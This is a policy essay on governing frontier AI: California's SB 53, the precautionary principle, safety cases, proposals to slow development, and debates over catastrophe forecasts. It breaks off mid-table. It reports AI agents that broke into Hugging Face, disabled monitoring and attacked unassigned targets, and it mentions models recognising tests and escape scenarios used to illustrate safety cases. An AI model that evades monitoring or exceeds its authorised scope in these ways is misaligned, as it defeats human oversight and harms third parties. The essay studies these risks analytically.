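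A developer may itself want stricter rules. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information.

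### Reasons not to write risks down

Lawyers often advise companies to avoid putting dangers in writing. Casper and colleagues quote guidance warning that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) as a case that a company lost partly because of its internal communication about risks. A company that takes this advice will have fewer documents to disclose, and its managers may learn less about the danger.

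They propose making the documents compulsory. A company would then break the law by writing nothing, and it would have a reason to reduce the risks it must describe to regulators, courts and the public. They call this the "7D effect", short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds".

A recent lawsuit shows why voluntary openness may not last. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), his complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that agents inside the company were able to disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Lawyers at rival labs may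 well conclude that OpenAI should have published less. A duty to disclose that applied to every developer would at least stop those labs from acting on that conclusion.

But such a duty has to be specific, and SB 53 mostly isn't. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures it requires, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) concludes that developers keep significant discretion over what their risk reports include. A cautious developer can therefore satisfy the law while disclosing little useful information.

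Few people are in a position to notice violations of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments limited who qualifies for whistleblower protection, leaving it narrower than its sponsors first proposed.

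Legislators could fix part of this by specifying the questions developers must answer. They could also bar plaintiffs from using an incident report as proof of fault but let them prove the same facts in other ways. This would make some lawsuits harder to win, but developers would have much less reason to write vague reports.

### Whether anyone uses the reports

California's incident reports go to an emergency agency, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The agency will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, as the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes.

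The people who read the information also need expertise. In late 2025 Bonta's office was still planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). More documents can even make things worse when few people can understand them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies use the volume and technical complexity of information to gain control over a regulator's decisions.

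Some important events may never be reported to the agency. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody is known to have been injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so the law may not have covered the best-known AI incident of the year, although it was written to produce evidence about AI risks. OpenAI's proposed amendment would bring similar break-ins closer to the law's scope. Schwab and colleagues also cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act that found no duty to report near misses.

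The same incident is the best available evidence that disclosure can change decisions. OpenAI published an account of it in July 2026. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and sued in November, and in the meantime OpenAI changed its position on SB 53. But this shows the value of the information more than the value of requiring its disclosure. OpenAI made much of the information public itself. The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and nothing in the public record shows that it rests on an SB 53 filing.

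Bonta says that the break-in was one of 80 known incidents (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) and that OpenAI failed to provide detailed information on dozens of the others (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI says it has been transparent. Bonta's office decided it needed more information and served a subpoena at the start of October (California Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*).

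It is too early to call SB 53 a failure. The law has been in force for less than a year, and a confidential report could have changed an official's mind without anyone else hearing of it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law as a critical first step, but they think California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The summaries due in 2027 would test the law much better if they also stated what officials did after reading each report.

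## The view that severe and irreversible harm justifies action before proof

Governments can learn more about a danger from mandatory reports, but the reports do not stop a company from creating one. Some scientists, campaigners and, lately, AI executives want governments to restrict AI development before anyone has proved that it is dangerous. They argue that some possible harms are so severe and lasting that nobody could undo them afterwards. Environmental lawyers call this kind of reasoning the precautionary principle.

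### Weak and strong versions

The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), points out that the principle has no universally accepted definition. A mild and influential version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

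Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration rules out lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for delay, but it does not require anyone to act. A minister can still reject a measure because it costs too much or would not work. A similar rule for AI would defeat the argument of NetChoice, the trade association that dismissed the harms in California's SB 1047 as "entirely theoretical", because NetChoice came close to demanding full certainty. Bommasani's group could accept Principle 15 without changing its position, since in 2024 it wanted only strong evidence before governments took steps that are hard to reverse.

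The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is much more detailed. Officials must first identify a possible harm and obtain a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. They may invoke the principle only if this evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain. Any measure they then take should meet several conditions:

- *Proportionality.* The measure should match the level of protection that society has chosen, without aiming at zero risk. Officials should consider milder alternatives, though a ban is sometimes the only possible response.
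- *Non-discrimination.* Officials should treat comparable cases alike.
- *Consistency.* The measure should resemble those already in force in similar areas where the data are complete.
- *Costs and benefits.* Officials should compare action with inaction, in the short and long term. They should include an economic analysis where feasible, but give public health more weight than money.
- *Review.* The measure is provisional. It stays while the data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high, and research continues in the meantime.

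Biological misuse of AI would probably meet the first requirement, because developers have tested for it and could not rule it out. A regulator could then require filters on dangerous questions, give vetted researchers fuller access, and review the rules when better uplift studies appear. Consistency is harder to achieve, because rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are strict, rules for textbooks about them hardly exist, and a chatbot that explains laboratory work resembles both. If models keep getting better at recognising tests, the data could also stay inconclusive for many years, and a provisional measure could become permanent despite the review condition.

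The conditions also don't settle how policymakers should respond. According to the European Commission, either doing nothing or funding research can be a legitimate response. The Commission calls the question of how much risk is acceptable "eminently political".

Stronger versions of this view put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. In 1998 a group of scientists and campaigners declared in the Wingspread Statement that the proponent of an activity should bear this burden rather than the public. The EU already requires companies to show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that authorities may extend this requirement to other products case by case, but the Commission says it "cannot be made a general rule". Anyone who wants AI developers to prove safety therefore needs a reason to treat frontier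 models like medicines rather than like most other products.

### The argument for reversing the burden on AI developers

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, is the best-known attempt to justify acting on AI risk before there is proof. Its 25 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The paper does not name the precautionary principle, but its argument is a strong form of it.

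Bengio and colleagues start from the limits of testing, which can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. The possible harms include permanently losing control of autonomous systems. Governments may also be unable to build enough expertise to find the problems themselves. The researchers conclude that nobody should treat powerful future models as "safe unless proven unsafe", and that developers, who know their systems best, should show that the risks are acceptable.

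Some proponents of this view want regulation to focus on the few most powerful AI systems and to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. They say governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict how much those systems may do on their own, and halt work on them if they show worrying abilities.

The paper's claim that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation" is convincing for some measures. A government that hires experts and never needs them has wasted money on salaries. But halting a system that turns out to be safe is much more expensive, and the paper doesn't estimate that cost. The claim is therefore a stronger argument for creating the power to halt development than for using it.

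Later statements rely on the same reasoning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough, and that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction. In July 2026, at the launch of the UN panel's report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it improves. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*.

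The lack of a guarantee is a weak argument by itself, because scientists cannot guarantee the safety of most new technologies.

### What a safety case would contain

A developer would meet the burden of proof by presenting a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a structured argument whose claims are falsifiable and supported by evidence. In it, the developer would identify the hazards, explain the safeguards, and show that the system will not cross certain red lines. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already write safety cases.

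Suppose a developer wants a new model to run its research experiments for six months. The developer's main claim might be that the model will not get onto the internet without permission. Three narrower claims could support it: the computers have no outside connection, monitoring software would notice an attempt to create one, and staff could shut the model down in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of hiring hackers to try to break out. If the model sent an outside message in the second month, the main claim would be false, and under the proposal the government would hold the developer liable.

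Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sort the arguments a developer can make for a model's safety into four kinds: the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it would not try, or trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The first is the easiest to make for a weak model. Bengio and colleagues think this makes safety cases politically practical, since people who expect AI to remain limited should expect it to pass easily.

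Tests alone cannot support a very strict standard. If a safeguard fails with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of $n$ attempts without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

as the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. To show that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and for once in a million it needs three million. The model also has to behave in the tests as it would in use. For very rare disasters, the developer would need a further argument, for instance that several unrelated safeguards would all have to fail at once.

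Making a safety case before training is even harder because there is no model to test. The developer would have to predict the new model's abilities from smaller ones, show that thieves could not steal it, and commit to stopping training at set points to run tests. This evidence would be weaker, but a government that waits until release may miss the danger. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test.

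Bengio and colleagues want governments to set the risk threshold and to employ experts and outside auditors, who would assess each safety case and run their own evaluations. They do not propose a number. In aviation, regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can check this against long records of how parts fail. AI regulators have no such records, and in the United States they also cannot act on a bad safety case, because CAISI, the federal testing centre, has no power to block a release.

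The developer's knowledge makes it the obvious choice to write a safety case but a poor judge of it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because its writers assumed that a plane with such a long flying record must be safe. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by paying a second team to write the case against the model.

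### A ban, a brake and a slower pace

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported doing so. Over 50,000 people, from the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak to the political strategist Steve Bannon, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter. A signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause.

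This is the most demanding form of the burden of proof. Even a developer with an excellent safety case would have to wait for most scientists and much of the public to agree. The statement does not specify who would determine whether either condition had been met, so a government that adopted it would have no clear point at which to lift the ban.

Employees of AI companies asked for much less in July 2026. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reports, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and says that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text. The signatories did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier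 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They wanted governments to have the means to slow AI development, which someone can support without believing that governments should slow it yet.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for a slowdown that would not halt training. He argued for it because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He wanted independent evaluators inside each company with the access of an employee, then limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

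Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spend it on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. A government considering any delay has little reason to expect it to improve safety unless it can name the research it expects from the extra time.

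Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would help against criminal misuse but do little about accidents inside the companies.

By the end of November, Amodei had moved from principles to an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the law to limit how quickly AI can improve AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait. Authorities could also block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk or lacked safeguards to match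 its abilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and says it will wait longer if they are still inadequate. The delay is more persuasive than an essay because it costs money, although outsiders cannot check whether the company would otherwise have been ready in November. Anthropic's own waiting period is much weaker than the one it proposes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters as saying that the company will try a wait of only 14 days, which leaves little time to find and correct a serious problem.

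Congress may take up some of these ideas. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and that their leaders have supported calls for an AI bill, but that the White House may resist it.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that rejects nuclear power as too risky may burn more coal, which also kills people. A regulator that keeps a new medicine off the market protects some patients from side effects and leaves others untreated. In his view, the principle seems workable only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

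Sunstein objects to the general rule that an activity must stop until someone proves it safe. He accepts mild versions of the precautionary principle, such as Principle 15. He also proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst risks when nobody can estimate their probability, as long as governments also consider what the precautions cost.

His objection applies well to AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent an invented but modest 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. A slowdown could also let a less careful country build the most powerful systems first. Someone who wanted proof of safety before acting could therefore also demand proof that a slowdown is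 safe, which nobody could supply.

### Gardiner's conditions, applied to AI

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes a solution in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts from a very cautious rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is absurd if applied everywhere. The economist John Harsanyi objected that it would make someone turn down a wonderful job in another city because the plane there might crash.

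Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet conditions he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

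The rule no longer applies to the plane journey, because crash rates are well known and the traveller cares a lot about the job. Sunstein's objection is also much weaker, because a risk on each side is no longer enough to trigger the rule.

Loss of control comes close to meeting the condition that probabilities cannot be estimated, because it has never happened and experts disagree about whether it is even plausible. Voice-cloning fraud does not meet the condition, because police and banks can count cases, even if they count them badly. Biological misuse falls in between, because experiments can measure how much AI helps with some of the steps.

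*Small gains.* This condition is the hardest to meet for AI, and whether it is met depends on the policy. If companies have to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, the public keeps every AI system it already has and gets later ones somewhat later. Developing tools for slowing AI down sacrifices even less, at least until they are used. But a ban with no end date could deprive a generation of cures, which would be a large loss for people with incurable diseases. Gardiner's principle therefore supports short delays much better than it supports the prohibition on superintelligence.

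Human extinction is an unacceptable outcome. But to justify caution, the worst case under the cautious option must also be better than the worst case under the alternatives, and this may not be true of a slowdown by one company or country. If the United States stopped developing powerful AI and another country lost control of such a system, Americans could suffer the same catastrophe.

Rivals also limit how much time a slowdown gains. If the leading company is two months ahead and pauses for six, its closest rival catches up after two, so the most advanced AI is delayed by two months rather than six. This is why, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts it, no single lab can "pull the brake alone". The same applies to countries. American companies that slowed down together could gain Amodei's extra year or two only if China were at least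 that far behind or slowed down too.

Amodei wants to protect the American lead by limiting exports of advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The limits may gain time, but they also make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept an agreement. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected the September proposal because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which doesn't slow development but suggests that they can cooperate on something.

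Companies sometimes follow an example. OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators soon after Anthropic did. But admitting evaluators burdens a company far less than months of delay would, so this is weak evidence that rivals would match a real slowdown.

*Realistic outcomes.* Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. The break-in supports part of this scenario, because the agents cooperated and attacked targets that nobody had given them. It does not show that such agents could keep control of the internet while everyone else tried to remove them. Calling the full scenario realistic is also a rough judgement of its probability, yet Gardiner's first condition assumes that reliable probabilities are missing. Gardiner can reply that people can often tell a credible threat from a fantasy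 without giving either a number. But informed people disagree about whether loss of control is a credible threat.

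## The view that policy should not rest on estimates of catastrophe

Many people have tried to put a probability on loss of control, which would be one way to settle whether it is a credible threat. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

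Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree that nobody knows how to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and conclude that governments should not base policy on numbers like Hinton's. They made the case in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They want governments to adopt measures that would be worth having whether the risk is large or negligible.

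### Why the probabilities lack support

A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of good predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three defences fail for estimates of human extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. The choice of class might change the estimate by 20%, a difference insurers can tolerate. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these helps much in estimating how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

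A good theory can support an estimate when there are no past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid wiping out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

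That leaves the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment that a record reveals very little about rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. A rival does the same but never goes below 1%, and so reports 1% even when the truth is one in a million. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and on those events their average scores differ by about 0.01 under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts. Across all events the gap is therefore about 0.0001. Luck changes each score far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1, so after $N$ forecasts the gap is visible only if

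$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{N}} \ll 0.0001$$

This requires $N$ to be well above ten million. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts, or a trillion under the Brier score, another common scoring rule.

The thought experiment is convincing about a dispute between estimates of 1% and one in a million. It is less convincing against an estimate of 10%, because a forecaster who gave 10% to each of a hundred similar events would look badly calibrated if none of them happened. No such set of events exists for AI, so the argument depends mostly on the lack of a reference class.

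Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so unsure forecasters have a reason to choose a number near the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but leave them out because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a fair rule for a debate about restrictions, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

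Their last argument is about legitimacy. A government that forbids a company to publish a model has to explain why, and the company could not check an explanation like "a group of forecasters felt that the risk was 3%". They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Applied strictly, this principle would rule out a lot of existing law, but it explains why they object much less to spending money on defences than to licensing AI developers.

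### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero. Because they expect experts to keep disagreeing about that risk, they ask governments to prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

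Most of the policies they recommend are meant to build resilience, a system's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. For them this means acting before any harm occurs, to make harm from shocks less frequent and less severe. They would fund research on risks, require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, hire technical experts into government, build early-warning systems and protect whistleblowers. They call such measures "no regret" policies. That is slightly overstated, because a hospital that spends money on security has less for nurses, but a mistaken ban would certainly cause far more regret.

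Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) uses software security as its model for policy. As the internet spread, worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, caused billions of dollars of damage. For a time, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Software companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, making browsers and operating systems safer, testing their code automatically and distributing fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Anyone could download fuzzers, which find flaws at a scale no human can match, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did.

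Phishing illustrates why Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions on models would work as well as defenses outside the model. A criminal may ask a model for a persuasive email to trick an employee. The model cannot distinguish that email from marketing, so a rule that stops the fraud also stops the marketing. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training act on the message when it arrives, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these defenses work regardless of who or what wrote it.

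Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to biology, where an attacker with perfect instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They want better screening of orders at companies that make synthetic DNA, records of who has access to dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to get past these controls and report the gaps.

They compare this with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing weights. Nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, and they think rivals can match the leading models within months. If a theft or a cheaper training method breaks that barrier, a country that spent its time on enforcement has few other defences.

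The weak point in the case for resilience is that governments have built little of it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are poorly defended and at real risk, and that Washington has taken no concrete action even on proposals that both camps support. Resilience needs legislation, budgets and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies by order. A fair comparison would therefore weigh licensing as governments would run it in practice against resilience as they would fund it. Since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan have also thought it plausible that better agents will shift the advantage in cybersecurity to attackers.

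### How far apart the forecasts are

The best evidence for their premise comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It brought together experts on global risks and "superforecasters", people who have predicted events over the next year or two unusually well. They spent months exchanging arguments and could earn money by persuading each other. For extinction caused by AI before 2100, Narayanan and Kapoor give these results:

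| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The estimates of an expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile differ by a factor of at least 100. Debate hardly narrowed the gap. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute reports that few participants changed their minds, and that those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that the estimates partly reflect a general outlook on how dangerous the world is. The experts were also more likely to have ties to effective altruism, a movement that pays unusual attention to extinction. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

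The format of the answer can affect estimates even more than the choice of people. When the institute surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than in percentages. One of its employees said that experts and superforecasters were probably less easily swayed. That is likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 1,000.

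AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was 18.3%. Respondents answered in December 2024, and only about 10% of those invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find people to invite.

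Respondents to the same survey were also inconsistent about when automation would arrive. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that it would be possible to automate every *occupation* by 2098. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If researchers can be this inconsistent about progress in their own field, a government should not put much trust in their 10% estimate either.

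The surveys are also hard to compare because they define disaster differently. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the 272 experts in the Delphi study judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, and the world can survive many losses of that size.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a white paper, describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute now repeats every month. About half of the variation in its forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty. An official who asked only one expert, even a well-chosen and frank one, would therefore miss a lot of the uncertainty.

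### Forecasts of capability can be checked

Most forecasts about AI concern what it will be able to do, and these prove right or wrong within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept them as a basis for policy if the question is precise and the answer matters beyond test performance. They mention a forecast on the website Metaculus that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The fine print defined parity by performance on graduate exams, so they agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

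By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. AI had progressed faster than most participants expected. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across this and three other AI tests, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. But participants expected far more progress than occurred in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply too cautious about technology.

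The monthly panel has since made the same mistake. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader commented that 33% meant five problems out of 15, so one should not put too much weight on this single result.

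In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had tested the model in March, so the panellists were partly wrong about what AI could already do.

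In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must outperform someone better than about 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, and cost at most five times as much as a person. Assuming most of the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because two earlier rounds of forecasts were underestimates, a government should treat these dates as more likely too late than too early, although progress on tests may not carry over to whole occupations.

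The tournament offers no support for trusting the catastrophe estimates of whoever forecast capabilities best. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, and the institute concludes that this accuracy is weak evidence of whose views are more credible. A government can therefore use capability forecasts to judge how soon it may need to be ready for a given kind of system, but they do not make the estimates of catastrophe more reliable.

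Even the answerable questions need careful reading. Some early figures reported as the panel's probabilities for different scenarios were predictions of how many panellists would choose each one. The institute revised its report after readers noticed the mistake, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

### The probability a decision needs

An official may need to know only whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below the level at which a measure becomes worthwhile, not the probability itself. A doctoral researcher who uses formal risk models recommends, in a comment on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, determining such thresholds first.

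Suppose a catastrophe would cost society $L$ and has probability $p$ if the government does nothing new. A measure costs $C$ and prevents a share $e$ of the loss. Without the measure, the expected cost is $pL$. With it, the expected cost is $C + p(1-e)L$. The measure is worthwhile if

$$C + p(1-e)L < pL,$$

which simplifies to $p > C/(eL)$. The threshold is therefore

$$p^* = \frac{C}{eL}$$

A measure that costs 250 units and prevents the whole loss ($e = 1$) has a threshold of 25% if the loss is 1,000 units and 0.25% if the loss is 100,000.

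Disagreement between forecasters affects the decision only if the threshold lies between their estimates. The median expert in the tournament gave 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Both should oppose the measure if the threshold is 25% and support it if the threshold is 0.25%. But if the measure prevented only half of the larger loss, the 0.25% threshold would rise to 0.5%, and the expert should then support the measure while the superforecaster should oppose it.

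To use the formula, the government would have to know more than $p$. A hundredfold error in $L$ moves the threshold by as much as the widest gap between estimates of $p$. Some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, which makes $L$ so large that $p^*$ is practically zero and any measure seems justified. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

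The value of $e$ gets the least attention but may matter most. If a restriction makes catastrophe more likely, for example by leaving defenders with worse tools than attackers, $e$ is negative and no probability of catastrophe can justify the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk. Aryeh L. Englander asked in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil how they could be confident of that if the whole subject is as uncertain as they say. The objection is a good one, because their evidence for the size and sign of $e$ is no better than other people's evidence for $p$.

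Surveys rarely ask about $e$. The Delphi study came closest when it asked its experts to judge each risk again, assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. According to IDM, every estimate fell, though five stayed above 10%. Asking this kind of question separately about each proposed measure would be much more useful to a minister than another poll on the chance of extinction.

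### Choosing without a probability

A decision-maker who refuses to use probabilities can still compare options by their regret, which is how much more an option costs than the best option would have. The invented figures below give total costs for three policies. The 300 for reporting rules assumes that the reports reveal the danger in time. It consists of 10 units for the reports, 250 for the strict limits the government then imposes, and 40 for harm done before the limits take effect.

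| Policy | Cost if AI is harmless | Cost if AI is dangerous | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
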